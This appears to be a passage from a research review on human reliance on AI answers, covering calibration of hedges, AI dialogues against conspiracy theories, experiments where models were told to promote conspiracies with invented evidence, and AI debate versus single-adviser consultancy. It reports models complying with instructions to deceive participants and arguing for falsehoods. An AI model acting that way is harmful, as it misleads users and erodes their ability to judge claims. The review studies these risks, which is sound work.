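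The calculation also assumes that people rely on wrong answers as readily as right ones. That had to be true in this experiment, because nobody saw the answers, but in ordinary use people can compare an answer with what they already know. The error rates are also out of date, since all three models date from 2024. The findings about people are likely to last longer. One is that people relied even more on plain answers, with no expression of certainty, than on strongly worded ones, which agrees with the results for the neutral tone.

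### Certainty scores on real fact-checks

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of an AI's stated certainty, using claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims, each with an AI verdict, a percentage showing the AI's certainty and two evidence documents that they could open. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

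The researchers balanced the claims so that the AI was right equally often when its certainty was high and when it was low. The certainty percentage therefore did not indicate whether a verdict was right, but people still used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones.

Even so, participants were good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. They used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, probably because the evidence was one click away. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. They said they had used the evidence in 68% of their decisions and the AI's certainty in 31%. Adding a written explanation of why the AI was uncertain did not significantly change how often they used its verdict.

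High and low certainty appeared on different claims, and there were only eight claims in total, so differences between the claims themselves may explain part of the 16-point gap between the two levels. People who chose more research had not necessarily rejected the verdict. The percentages were also easy to misread. For example, the AI called the windmill claim false with 31% certainty, which a literal reader could take to mean that the claim was probably true.

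People interpret confidence percentages in different ways. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), some of the eight participants took the percentage to be the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so she would not need to.

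The same researchers showed 5,151 people AI answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, with various indicators of confidence or sources. The indicators slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy people found the AI, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. People who ask about a disputed claim often never find out, so their first impression may last.

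How an interface displays uncertainty can also affect acceptance. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw uncertainty marked on individual words agreed with the AI more than people who saw other displays, but were no more confident in its answers.

### Why a hedge has to track accuracy

Wu and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Kim and colleagues as evidence that people are less likely to accept an AI's wrong answers when it opens with "I'm not sure, but." But a hedge can also make people reject right answers, so its value depends on which answers the AI hedges.

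Suppose an AI gives 100 verdicts, 80 right and 20 wrong. Suppose also that people accept 80% of the verdicts it states plainly and 50% of those it hedges, and have no other way to tell which verdicts are right. The table shows what happens if the AI hedges 20 of its verdicts.

| Verdicts the AI hedges | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Share of accepted verdicts that are right |
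|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| 20 at random (16 right, 4 wrong) | 59.2 | 14.8 | 80% |
| 10 right and 10 wrong | 61 | 13 | 82% |
| The 20 wrong ones | 64 | 10 | 86% |

Random hedges make people accept fewer verdicts without making them better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. People accept 4.8 fewer right verdicts and 1.2 fewer wrong ones. If doubting a truth is as bad as accepting a falsehood, hedging helps only when more than half of the hedged verdicts are wrong, but that threshold falls to a quarter if accepting a falsehood is three times as bad.

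*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) shows the same problem in an experiment with real people, though the task was a puzzle and not a factual dispute. The 210 participants read conversations in which a person described a puzzle piece and an AI chose one. They could not see which piece the AI chose and had to decide from its message whether to accept the choice. Three of the five groups saw a precise description of the chosen piece.

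| What the AI's message contained | Right choices accepted | Wrong choices accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, plus hedges on about half of the wrong choices and no right ones | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, plus hedges wherever the AI's own uncertainty was high | 60.1% | 50.2% |

The researchers could place the hedges in the second row only because they knew which choices were wrong. A real system would have to rely on its own uncertainty, as in the third row. Here, that uncertainty was barely better than chance at identifying mistakes, and it led to hedges on 29 wrong choices and 13 right ones.

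More than half of those hedged choices were wrong, so by the rule above the hedges should have helped. They did not, because people reacted more strongly to hedges on right choices. Hedging reduced acceptance of right choices from 87% to 49%, and of wrong choices from 57% to 41%. Multiplying these drops by the number of hedges suggests that the hedges led people to reject about as many right choices as wrong ones. The groups were small, and the differences between the first and third rows were not statistically significant, but people who saw the AI's own hedges were significantly worse at telling right choices from wrong ones than people who saw the well-placed hedges.

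### How well models' words match their accuracy

Chatbots often give no hint that an answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail removed. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no unprompted hedge.

Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a reader would have been right to trust the hedged answers less. But the models hedged only about 17% of their answers. A reader who took the absence of a hedge as a sign of accuracy, as people do when a warning label is missing, would have accepted many mistakes.

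The models often had to guess when the researchers removed a key detail from a question, but they asked for clarification or declined to answer only about a third of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0% of the time. They hedged 27.3% of these wrong answers, compared with 22.3% of their wrong answers to the complete questions. The researchers used the lowest available reasoning settings, so the models might do better at higher ones.

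Stronger commercial models also use hedging words loosely. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model the same question repeatedly and treated the consistency of its answers as its real confidence, then calculated the average confidence behind each phrase, such as "it is likely" or "I think".

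The averages for these phrases were close together, with a typical spread of 16% of the overall average for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They would have been far apart if models used the phrases carefully. The same phrase could also stand for different levels of confidence in different tests. Models ranked the phrases fairly consistently, but for most models this consistency came largely from the difference between hedging and not hedging at all. Users can therefore learn little from whether a chatbot writes "probably" or "possibly". Even a perfect match between phrasing and confidence would not guarantee accuracy, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

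*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies finding that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance. They also take the word to mean a higher chance when the outcome is more serious, so if a chatbot calls both deafness and insomnia "possible" side effects, people may think deafness is the more likely one.

Stating confidence as a number removes the ambiguity, but models' numbers are not necessarily accurate. Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models and found calibration errors as high as 44%. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on logic puzzles that did not contain enough information for a definite answer. The model was wrongly certain in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could say "I don't know", and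 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. Larger models tend to be less overconfident.

Developers may predict an AI's errors better by measuring how consistent its answers are than by asking it how sure it is. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was wrong about five times as often on the sentences where its repeated runs disagreed most as on the rest, which it got wrong about 8% of the time. A chatbot that hedged only its inconsistent answers would give users a much clearer warning than the wording of current models does. Even then, most of the hedged answers would be right, so the hedges would help only if accepting a false answer is worse than doubting a true one.

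Users can partly correct for a badly calibrated AI. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, found that people learn from repeated experience to adjust both their general trust in an AI and the weight they give its stated confidence. To do this, they need to find out whether its answers were right. People can check a weather forecast the next day, but someone who asks a chatbot about a disputed political claim may wait months for a reliable answer, and may not believe it.

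## Conversations about conspiracy theories, and corrections afterwards

Conspiracy theories attribute events to secret plots by powerful people. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports two experiments in which believers discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo. The results challenged the view of many psychologists that evidence could do little to change belief in these theories because they satisfy needs such as a sense of control.

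Participants first described a theory they believed and why they believed it. The AI condensed this into one sentence, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). It then argued against the theory for three rounds, which took about eight minutes, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second, or roughly 20% of its starting level. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the people who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Belief had not significantly rebounded two months later. The effect was only 5.8 points among people who rated the theory as extremely important to them.

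These figures predate a correction. In 2026 the journal *Science* issued a notice about the study, which Phelan summarised in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. In September 2026 they added corrected data to the study's archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the average reduction is still about 20%. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* also reports a substantial reduction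 in belief, in an experiment where 1,224 believers took part and the conversations were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In the 2024 experiments, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The experiments therefore could not show whether an AI would be as persuasive when arguing for a falsehood.

### An AI that argues for the theory

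*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. The version revised and retitled in July 2026 covers four experiments with 3,996 Americans.

People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and took part only if they rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against the theory. In every experiment but the third, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

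The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. The safeguards made almost no difference, as the standard version tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. The table shows the average change in belief for these and most of the other models, and what share of the AI's claims in favour of the theory were false.

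| AI | Belief after it argued for the theory | Belief after it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

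With either version of GPT-4o that was free to lie, the two effects did not differ significantly in size. This is a cleaner comparison than He and colleagues could make with their partisan bots, whose mistakes fell on whichever headlines the bots happened to get wrong. Here chance decided whether a person heard the case for a theory or the case against it, and people followed the wrong verdict about as readily as the right one. With the figures for standard GPT-4o, an AI that argued the correct side of a false theory with probability q would move people toward the truth by an average of

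12.9 × q − 11.9 × (1 − q)

points. It would do harm if it were right less than 48% of the time, which is close to the 50% threshold for people who cannot tell right verdicts from wrong ones at all.

One sign that the truth had an advantage came from the first experiment, where 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The scale may explain part of this gap, because people who started above 60 could not rise by 40 points and people who started below 40 could not fall by that much. The average starting point was 55, so the limit probably affected more of the people who heard the case for the theory.

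The study also deliberately selected participants who were unsure. Firm believers and sceptics might resist an AI more, and might resist falsehoods more than truths. For example, a sceptic who already knows why jet trails form could recognise a bad argument that they are chemicals.

### How people rated the AI that misled them

People's trust in AI rose even when the AI was wrong. In the first experiment, before participants learned that the AI might have deceived them, trust had risen by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among those who heard the case for the theory and by 0.37 among those who heard the case against. Participants also rated the arguments for the theory as stronger (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5), more informative and more collaborative, and they found the AI about equally unbiased in both roles. The second experiment gave similar results.

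One reason may be that participants had picked theories they found partly believable, so an AI that argued for the theory was partly agreeing with them. The case for a conspiracy theory may also contain more surprising information than the case against it.

However, in the paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments, people rated the AI more highly when it argued against the theory. This contradicts the abstract and the first two experiments, and the researchers do not explain the discrepancy. The first two experiments show no sign that people noticed when the AI misled them and rated it lower, but it would be unsafe to conclude that they prefer an AI that does so.

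### Correcting the false beliefs

Before leaving, participants assigned to hear the case for a conspiracy theory received a two-part correction. First they read that the AI might have used false or invented information, and had to confirm that they understood this. Then they talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full text of the first conversation, including the instructions to promote the theory, and was tasked with identifying and rebutting each false claim.

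One participant's rating for the theory that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10 after the correction.

On average the changes were smaller but followed the same pattern. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below where it had been before the first conversation. In the second, belief fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below its starting point.

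The researchers conclude that the correction more than undid the damage. People did end up believing the theory less than they had at the start, but the correction was itself a conversation with an AI that supplied evidence against the theory. In the first experiment, people who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below where they started, a drop about twice as large as that of people who heard a false case first and then the correction. In the second experiment, the drops were 12.9 and 3.2 points. Some of the false case's effect may therefore have persisted. However, the two groups are not strictly comparable, because the correcting AI had to rebut particular claims rather than argue against the theory as a whole.

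Participants also knew what the researchers wanted them to think. They had just confirmed in writing that an AI had probably misled them, so keeping their rating high would have looked like a failure to understand. Because the disclosure and the rebuttal always came together, we cannot tell from the experiments how much each contributed. Telling people that the AI had instructions to promote the theory might have been enough to cause much of the fall in ratings.

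In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against their theory also received a corrective conversation, and their belief in it stayed low. So people did not simply reverse whatever the first AI had told them once they heard it might have lied. The content of the second conversation seems to have mattered, although it presumably favoured the same side in both groups.

Nobody knows how long a false belief would last without a correction, because when the AI promoted falsehoods, the researchers had an ethical duty to correct them the same day. The 2024 experiments could follow people for two months because the AI had told them the truth.

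### Telling the AI to use only accurate information

In the third experiment, the researchers told standard GPT-4o that its arguments must always be accurate and truthful. This instruction made little difference to how well it argued against a theory, but reduced its effect when arguing for one from 11.9 points to 4.6.

The instruction worked partly by making the AI refuse. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, the AI did not try to, and it often ended up arguing against the theory once it began to list accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the others, the AI promoted the theory but raised belief by only about 7.6 points, 64% of its earlier effect. The researchers attribute the improvement largely to refusals, but by a rough calculation, weaker arguments account for about 4.3 points of the drop in the AI's average effect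 and refusals for the remaining 3.

Even accurate information could mislead. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, standard GPT-4o still raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as in the average conversation. An AI can do this by choosing facts that point one way and leaving out the context. For instance, the CIA ran secret mind-control experiments in the 1950s, and an AI could mention this to make the theory about aircraft sound plausible without saying anything false. Checking such an argument claim by claim would turn up little to rebut.

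A higher share of false claims did not go with more persuasion in the fourth experiment either. Gemini had the highest share of false claims when promoting theories and the smallest effect of the three models in the table that took part, while Claude had the lowest share and the largest effect. The models differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the finding that a misleading case does not depend on false statements.

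GPT-5.2, the fourth model in that experiment, was the only one that mostly did not follow instructions to promote the theory. It tried to promote the theory in 21.4% of those conversations, argued against it in 62.5% and refused outright in 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points as a result. Developers can evidently build this resistance into a capable model, although the other three companies had not done so. Because only about 2% of the theories were true, a model that argued against every theory would have scored just as well, and the experiment hardly tested how GPT-5.2 would handle a real conspiracy.

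### Believing a theory and posting about it

People whose private beliefs changed did not always change what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it.

After the AI had argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. When Claude and Grok argued for the theory, the share who would post in its favour rose by about 9 points, which was not statistically significant for either model. Gemini had no detectable effect, although all three models had moved beliefs about as far toward the theory as away from it.

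People may be more careful about repeating a claim when their reputation is at stake. Someone who now thinks a theory is 70% likely may not want to be seen promoting it. If so, counting what people repeat online would underestimate how often an AI has misled them.

### Do people yield to the source or to the reasons?

Researchers have tried two ways to test whether people defer to the AI or respond to its reasons. One is to take away the reasons, which would not affect how much people change their minds if they deferred entirely to the source. The other is to keep the same words but change the source, which would make no difference if people responded only to the reasons.

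In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed or changed one feature of the 2024 conversation at a time. They ran two experiments, the first with 1,290 participants and GPT-4, and the second with 903 participants and GPT-5.2. All participants believed the theory they discussed.

| What participants experienced | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
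| The usual conversation | 10.9 |
| The AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI's answers were about half as long | 13.8 |
| The AI gave no evidence or arguments | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| The usual conversation | 14.6 |
| One message from the AI, tailored to the person's belief | 11.8 |
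| A conversation about something unrelated | 1.4 |

The effect was clearly weaker only in the version without evidence and arguments. The AI still said the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to sympathy, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

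The 3.8-point fall is a rough estimate of how much an AI's verdict lowers belief when the AI gives no evidence. It is about a third of the usual effect, and some of it may not be due to the AI, since belief also fell by 1.4 points after unrelated conversations in the second experiment. The other comparisons are less precise. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, more than half of the whole effect, so it could have missed a moderate increase in resistance caused by knowing that the AI wanted to persuade.

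Facts and arguments therefore matter a great deal, but people do not necessarily check them. Most participants could not have verified a claim about the melting point of steel during a short conversation, so they had to trust it or judge it by how plausible it sounded. In the experiments where the AI promoted conspiracy theories, invented evidence persuaded people too. People seem to want reasons before they change their minds, but they often accept the facts behind those reasons because the AI has stated them.

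*Just the Facts* includes a pooled analysis of three experiments with 2,594 participants, in which each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale was associated with 2.1 points more belief change. People with low trust still changed their beliefs by 10.7 points. In the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, people who trusted AI more moved further both toward false theories and away from them, so trust made them easier to persuade but no better at judging what they were told. Frequent users of AI were harder to persuade in either direction, and political views made no reliable difference.

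### The same words from a human

If people defer to AI because they see it as neutral or unusually knowledgeable, an AI should lose influence when they think it is a person. Two studies tested this and found no loss of influence.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues told some of their 955 participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert. Both groups talked to GPT-4o. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, with no significant difference between the groups. When asked for comments afterwards, 45% of the expert group wrote as if they had talked to a person, while 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

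Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that discussing COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a chatbot reduced belief in them less when participants knew it was an AI. The other participants believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points among those who knew it was an AI and by 13.8 points among those who thought it was a human. The second group also saw the chatbot as more neutral and less of a threat to their freedom to decide for themselves.

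The size of that difference is uncertain because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human. Those people resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, but they may have been more suspicious in general and so harder to persuade. If so, excluding them from only the human-label group would make that label look more effective than it was. Still, a working paper by Goel and colleagues, cited by Boissin and colleagues, also found that corrections written by AI worked better when people thought they came from a human expert.

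Neither study supports the idea that people give up conspiracy theories because they see machines as objective. But a warning about the source can make good arguments less effective, as DiGiuseppe and Robison found when they told people that ChatGPT was biased against their party. A good reputation can help. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, people's existing beliefs had less influence on their reactions to an automated fact-checker when the researchers described it as 97% accurate.

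### Theories about events still unfolding

For older conspiracy theories, an AI can draw on evidence from decades of investigations. Hardly any such evidence exists in the first days after an event, so an AI that depended on facts alone should struggle. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this shortly after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

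The experiments included 472 people with conspiratorial views about the first event and 1,042 with such views about the second. Some discussed their theory with a Gemini model instructed to argue against it. Others read a list of 15 facts about the event, with citations to news reports. The rest debated with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better companions.

The conversation about the theory lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment, compared with the conversation about pets. Compared with the list of facts, it lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points, so the list accounted for a drop of only about a point. In *Just the Facts*, a single message persuaded people almost as well as a conversation, but that message, unlike the list, addressed the person's own reasons for believing.

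Gemini changed its approach when it had little information. In the Trump experiment, it used evidence and logic less than the AI had in conversations about older theories. It talked more about how much was still unknown, asked more questions and more often advised people to rely on credible sources. More was known about Kirk's killer, and Gemini's arguments in those conversations resembled the ones about older theories.

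The fall in belief could be a sensible response to reasons. Someone who is confident of a plot a week after a shooting usually has little evidence, and pointing this out is a good argument for being less sure. But the same argument would work just as well against a theory that later turned out to be true. Researchers could not verify every theory at the time, so a fall in belief does not necessarily mean that people's beliefs became more accurate.

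In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, the AI wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered. Only seven of these involved people who qualified for the main analysis, too few to show how people react to a chatbot that denies a widely reported event. Leaving these conversations out hardly changed the immediate results.

The evidence is mixed on whether the conversations made people more sceptical of later theories. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had discussed the first one with Gemini were less likely to think that the truth would be hidden from most people. But after a mass shooting at a church in Michigan, people who had discussed Kirk's death with Gemini were no less inclined than other participants to suspect a conspiracy.

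### When another source disagrees

None of these experiments tested which source people believe when they see an AI's verdict next to a Community Note, a human fact-check or another AI's answer that contradicts it. DeVerna and colleagues showed ChatGPT's answers and human-written checks to different people, so nobody had to choose between them. DiGiuseppe and Robison warned participants about the chatbot's politics but did not tell them that any particular answer was wrong.

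In the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, one AI corrected another, which resembles what happens on X when Grok disagrees with a Community Note or with Perplexity. But participants heard from the two AIs one after the other, and the researchers told them beforehand that the first had probably used false information, whereas nobody tells X users which side to distrust. Experiments in which two AIs argue before a judge come closer to the situation on X.

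If people respond mainly to evidence that addresses their own reasons, existing results suggest that a chatbot that answers their objections could persuade them more than a conflicting Community Note of a sentence or two. The note might still be more persuasive if it linked to convincing proof, because length alone made little difference in *Just the Facts*. Political loyalty could also affect which one people believe when the source has a partisan reputation.

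Everyone in the experiments received a correction within minutes, tailored to the exact falsehoods they had heard. Outside the laboratory, someone misled by a chatbot must first suspect a problem and then look for better information. Ratings in the first two experiments suggest that few would become suspicious on their own, since people found the misleading AI informative and trusted AI more after talking to it.

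A simple calculation shows how much this matters. In the first experiment, the false case raised belief by 13.6 points and the correction lowered it by 19.2. If only a share s of people found an equally good correction, average belief would end up

13.6 − 19.2 × s

points above its starting level. About 71% of people would have to find the correction just to bring the average back to where it began, or 77% with the figures from the second experiment. If one in ten found it, belief would still be 11.7 points too high.

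Even that may be optimistic, because the people most likely to look for a correction are those who already doubt what they heard. On X, a Community Note appears under the post itself, so readers don't have to look for it, but few of the posts that users ask Grok to check get one. A note also corrects the post rather than Grok's answer, so someone Grok misled would have to return to the post to learn that Grok was wrong.

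## One AI adviser or two: judging COVID-19 claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) had people judge disputed claims about COVID-19 after hearing either from one AI adviser, which might be arguing for the wrong answer, or from two advisers on opposite sides. The two-adviser setup is a controlled version of the choice a reader faces when Grok calls a post true and Perplexity calls it false.

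### How consultancy and debate work

Researchers call the format with one adviser consultancy. A session went as follows:

1. The judge read a claim, answered "true" or "false" and gave a confidence from 0 to 100.
2. The researchers assigned GPT-4o an answer at random, and it wrote a short argument for that answer, whether or not it was right.
3. The judge replied with questions or comments, and the AI responded. There were three rounds of argument in all.
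4. The judge answered "true" or "false" again, gave a new confidence and explained the decision.

In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. They presented their cases in the first round, attacked each other's arguments in the second, and defended their own in the third. The judge could question either copy during the debate.

The researchers gave the AI web pages to cite, including misinformation that supported the false answers, and told it to put winning ahead of complete honesty. The judges could not see the sources and had to rely on the arguments.

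Consultancy resembles asking a single chatbot for a ruling. The user hears one side and can ask follow-up questions, but nobody points out what the answer left out. One published session shows how this can go wrong. The claim was that air conditioning had been shown to carry droplets containing the coronavirus, which the study counted as true. The judge first answered "true" with a confidence of 75. The AI, which had to argue for "false", mentioned a study suggesting that air conditioning had helped droplets spread in a restaurant in Guangzhou, but blamed the direction of the airflow rather than the air conditioning itself.

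The judge then asked whether air conditioners recirculate air that can contain the virus. The AI agreed that they can recirculate air, but moved on to the different question of whether this had been proven to infect anyone. The judge switched to "false" with a confidence of 100. An opposing debater could have pointed out that the AI had conceded most of the claim.

Michael and colleagues, who introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate, saw the same weakness when people played the adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the judges' errors in their work arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

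### The judges and the claims

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 Americans about COVID-19 and chose 68 with clear and consistent views. Half held mainstream scientific views. The other half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective.

Each of the 121 claims had to be specific enough to check, plausible whether true or false, and on a subject where people's existing beliefs were likely to affect their answers. Some concerned familiar controversies, such as whether the drug hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients. Others were more technical, such as whether talking produces droplets that stay in the air for eight to 14 minutes. The researchers balanced true and false claims, so answering "false" to everything would have been right about half the time.

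All 68 people took part in consultancies, which produced 448 usable sessions. The researchers then invited 51 of the 68 back for debates, which produced another 448.

### Debate improved accuracy and consultancy did not

| Format | Right before hearing the AI | Right afterwards | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | −1.4 |
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | +6.9 |

Judges were 10.1 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Part of this lead arose because they started the debate sessions slightly more accurate. Measured by the change in accuracy, debate's advantage was 8.3 points. A later experiment with human judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), also found that debate improved accuracy and consultancy did not.

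According to the paper's abstract, debate improved the accuracy of judges with mainstream beliefs by up to 15.2%. Their final answers were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but their accuracy rose by only 6.9 points from before a debate to after it. The other 8.3 points arose because they lost accuracy in consultancy, began the debate sessions with more right answers than the consultancy sessions, or both.

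Among sceptics, debate beat consultancy by 4.7 points. But the average gain from a debate across both groups was also 6.9 points, so the sceptics must have gained about as much from debates as the mainstream judges did. The difference between the mainstream judges' 15.2 points and the sceptics' 4.7 therefore comes more from how the two groups did in consultancy than from how much each benefited from hearing two sides.

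### How often judges followed right and wrong advice

The researchers chose at random which answer the adviser defended in the consultancy sessions, so these sessions allow the most important comparison for studying deference. The table covers only sessions in which the adviser argued against the judge's initial answer.

| Judges | Gave up a wrong answer when the adviser was right | Gave up a right answer when the adviser was wrong | Gap (points) |
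|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74.7% | 50.7% | 24.0 |
| Mainstream | 77.5% | 60.5% | 17.0 |
| Sceptical | 72.1% | 39.1% | 33.0 |

The 24-point gap shows that judges had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but an adviser arguing for a falsehood still talked them out of a right answer half the time. The gap is larger than the 14-point gap in the datasets Berger and colleagues reanalysed. The COVID-19 judges were also much more willing to change their minds in general, perhaps because their adviser could argue and answer questions.

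This ability didn't make the judges more accurate overall, because they started with more right answers than wrong ones, about 61 to 39 in every 100 sessions. The adviser was wrong in half of the sessions, so it opposed about 31 of the right answers, and the judges changed 15.6 of them. It also opposed about 19 of the wrong answers, and the judges changed 14.4 of those. The net loss is 1.2 right answers, close to the measured drop of 1.4 points.

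The gap may also partly reflect what people already knew, rather than how well they judged the arguments. Some people who started with a right answer probably knew something about the subject, which would help them resist a wrong adviser. People who started with a wrong answer may more often have been guessing, and so would have been easily persuaded by any adviser, right or wrong.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, raised a similar possibility about an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot did better than either the people or the chatbot alone. They reanalysed the data and suggested that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. This strategy can work well, but it does not require skill at spotting bad arguments, and it stops working when the questions are too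 hard for the person to know any of the answers.

A cleaner test would compare people who are equally unsure about the same claim, with some hearing the right side and others the wrong one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues came closer to this in their experiments on conspiracy theories. They found almost no difference between the two groups when the AI was free to invent evidence.

### Why sceptics resisted wrong advice better

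Mainstream judges gave up a right answer 60.5% of the time when the adviser was wrong, compared with 39.1% for sceptics. Sceptics followed right advice nearly as often as mainstream judges did (72.1% versus 77.5%), so general stubbornness, which would have made them resist right advice too, does not explain the difference well.

If both groups had started with 61.4% of their answers right, these rates imply that consultancy would have lowered mainstream judges' accuracy by 3.6 percentage points and raised sceptics' accuracy by 1.9.

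The AI's sources may be part of the reason. In the session about air conditioning, it supported the wrong answer with links to the World Health Organization, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and American broadcasters. An adviser that misuses respected sources should be most persuasive to people who trust those sources, who are more likely to hold mainstream views. But the judge in that session was a sceptic, so distrust of official bodies was not a reliable defence. The study did not test whether the sources made a difference.

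Another possible explanation is that sceptics were right on claims where they held firm views, while mainstream judges were right on claims where they relied mostly on a general impression. This could have happened because the researchers matched claims to each person's survey answers, so the groups didn't necessarily judge the same claims. Firm views are harder to change, whether or not the person is good at judging arguments.

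Chance may also have contributed, since each group's percentages rest on only about 40 to 80 sessions. If the sessions are independent, the 21-point difference in resistance to wrong advice has a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 38 points, so it is probably real. But the interval for the difference between the two gaps, 33 points and 17, runs from about −9 to +41, which includes zero. The data therefore support the claim that sceptics were harder to mislead in this experiment, but not that they were better at telling good advice from bad.

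In the experiments on left- and right-leaning bots, a person's politics made little difference to how they responded to correct verdicts. In this study, people's beliefs seem to have mattered most when the AI was wrong, and those with more accurate general beliefs about COVID-19 were more easily persuaded to give up a right answer. This result is a reason not to assume that only people with fringe beliefs need protection from a misleading AI.

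### Confidence after hearing one side or two

People who have heard only one side of a dispute may become more certain without becoming more accurate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which penalises a confident mistake more heavily than a hesitant one. For each answer, the score is

(c − o)²

where c is the stated confidence as a fraction and o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Someone who is 90% confident scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong. The average over many answers is the person's overall score, and lower is better. Always stating 50% gives exactly 0.25.

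| Format | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.266 | 0.335 |
| Debate | 0.272 | 0.231 |

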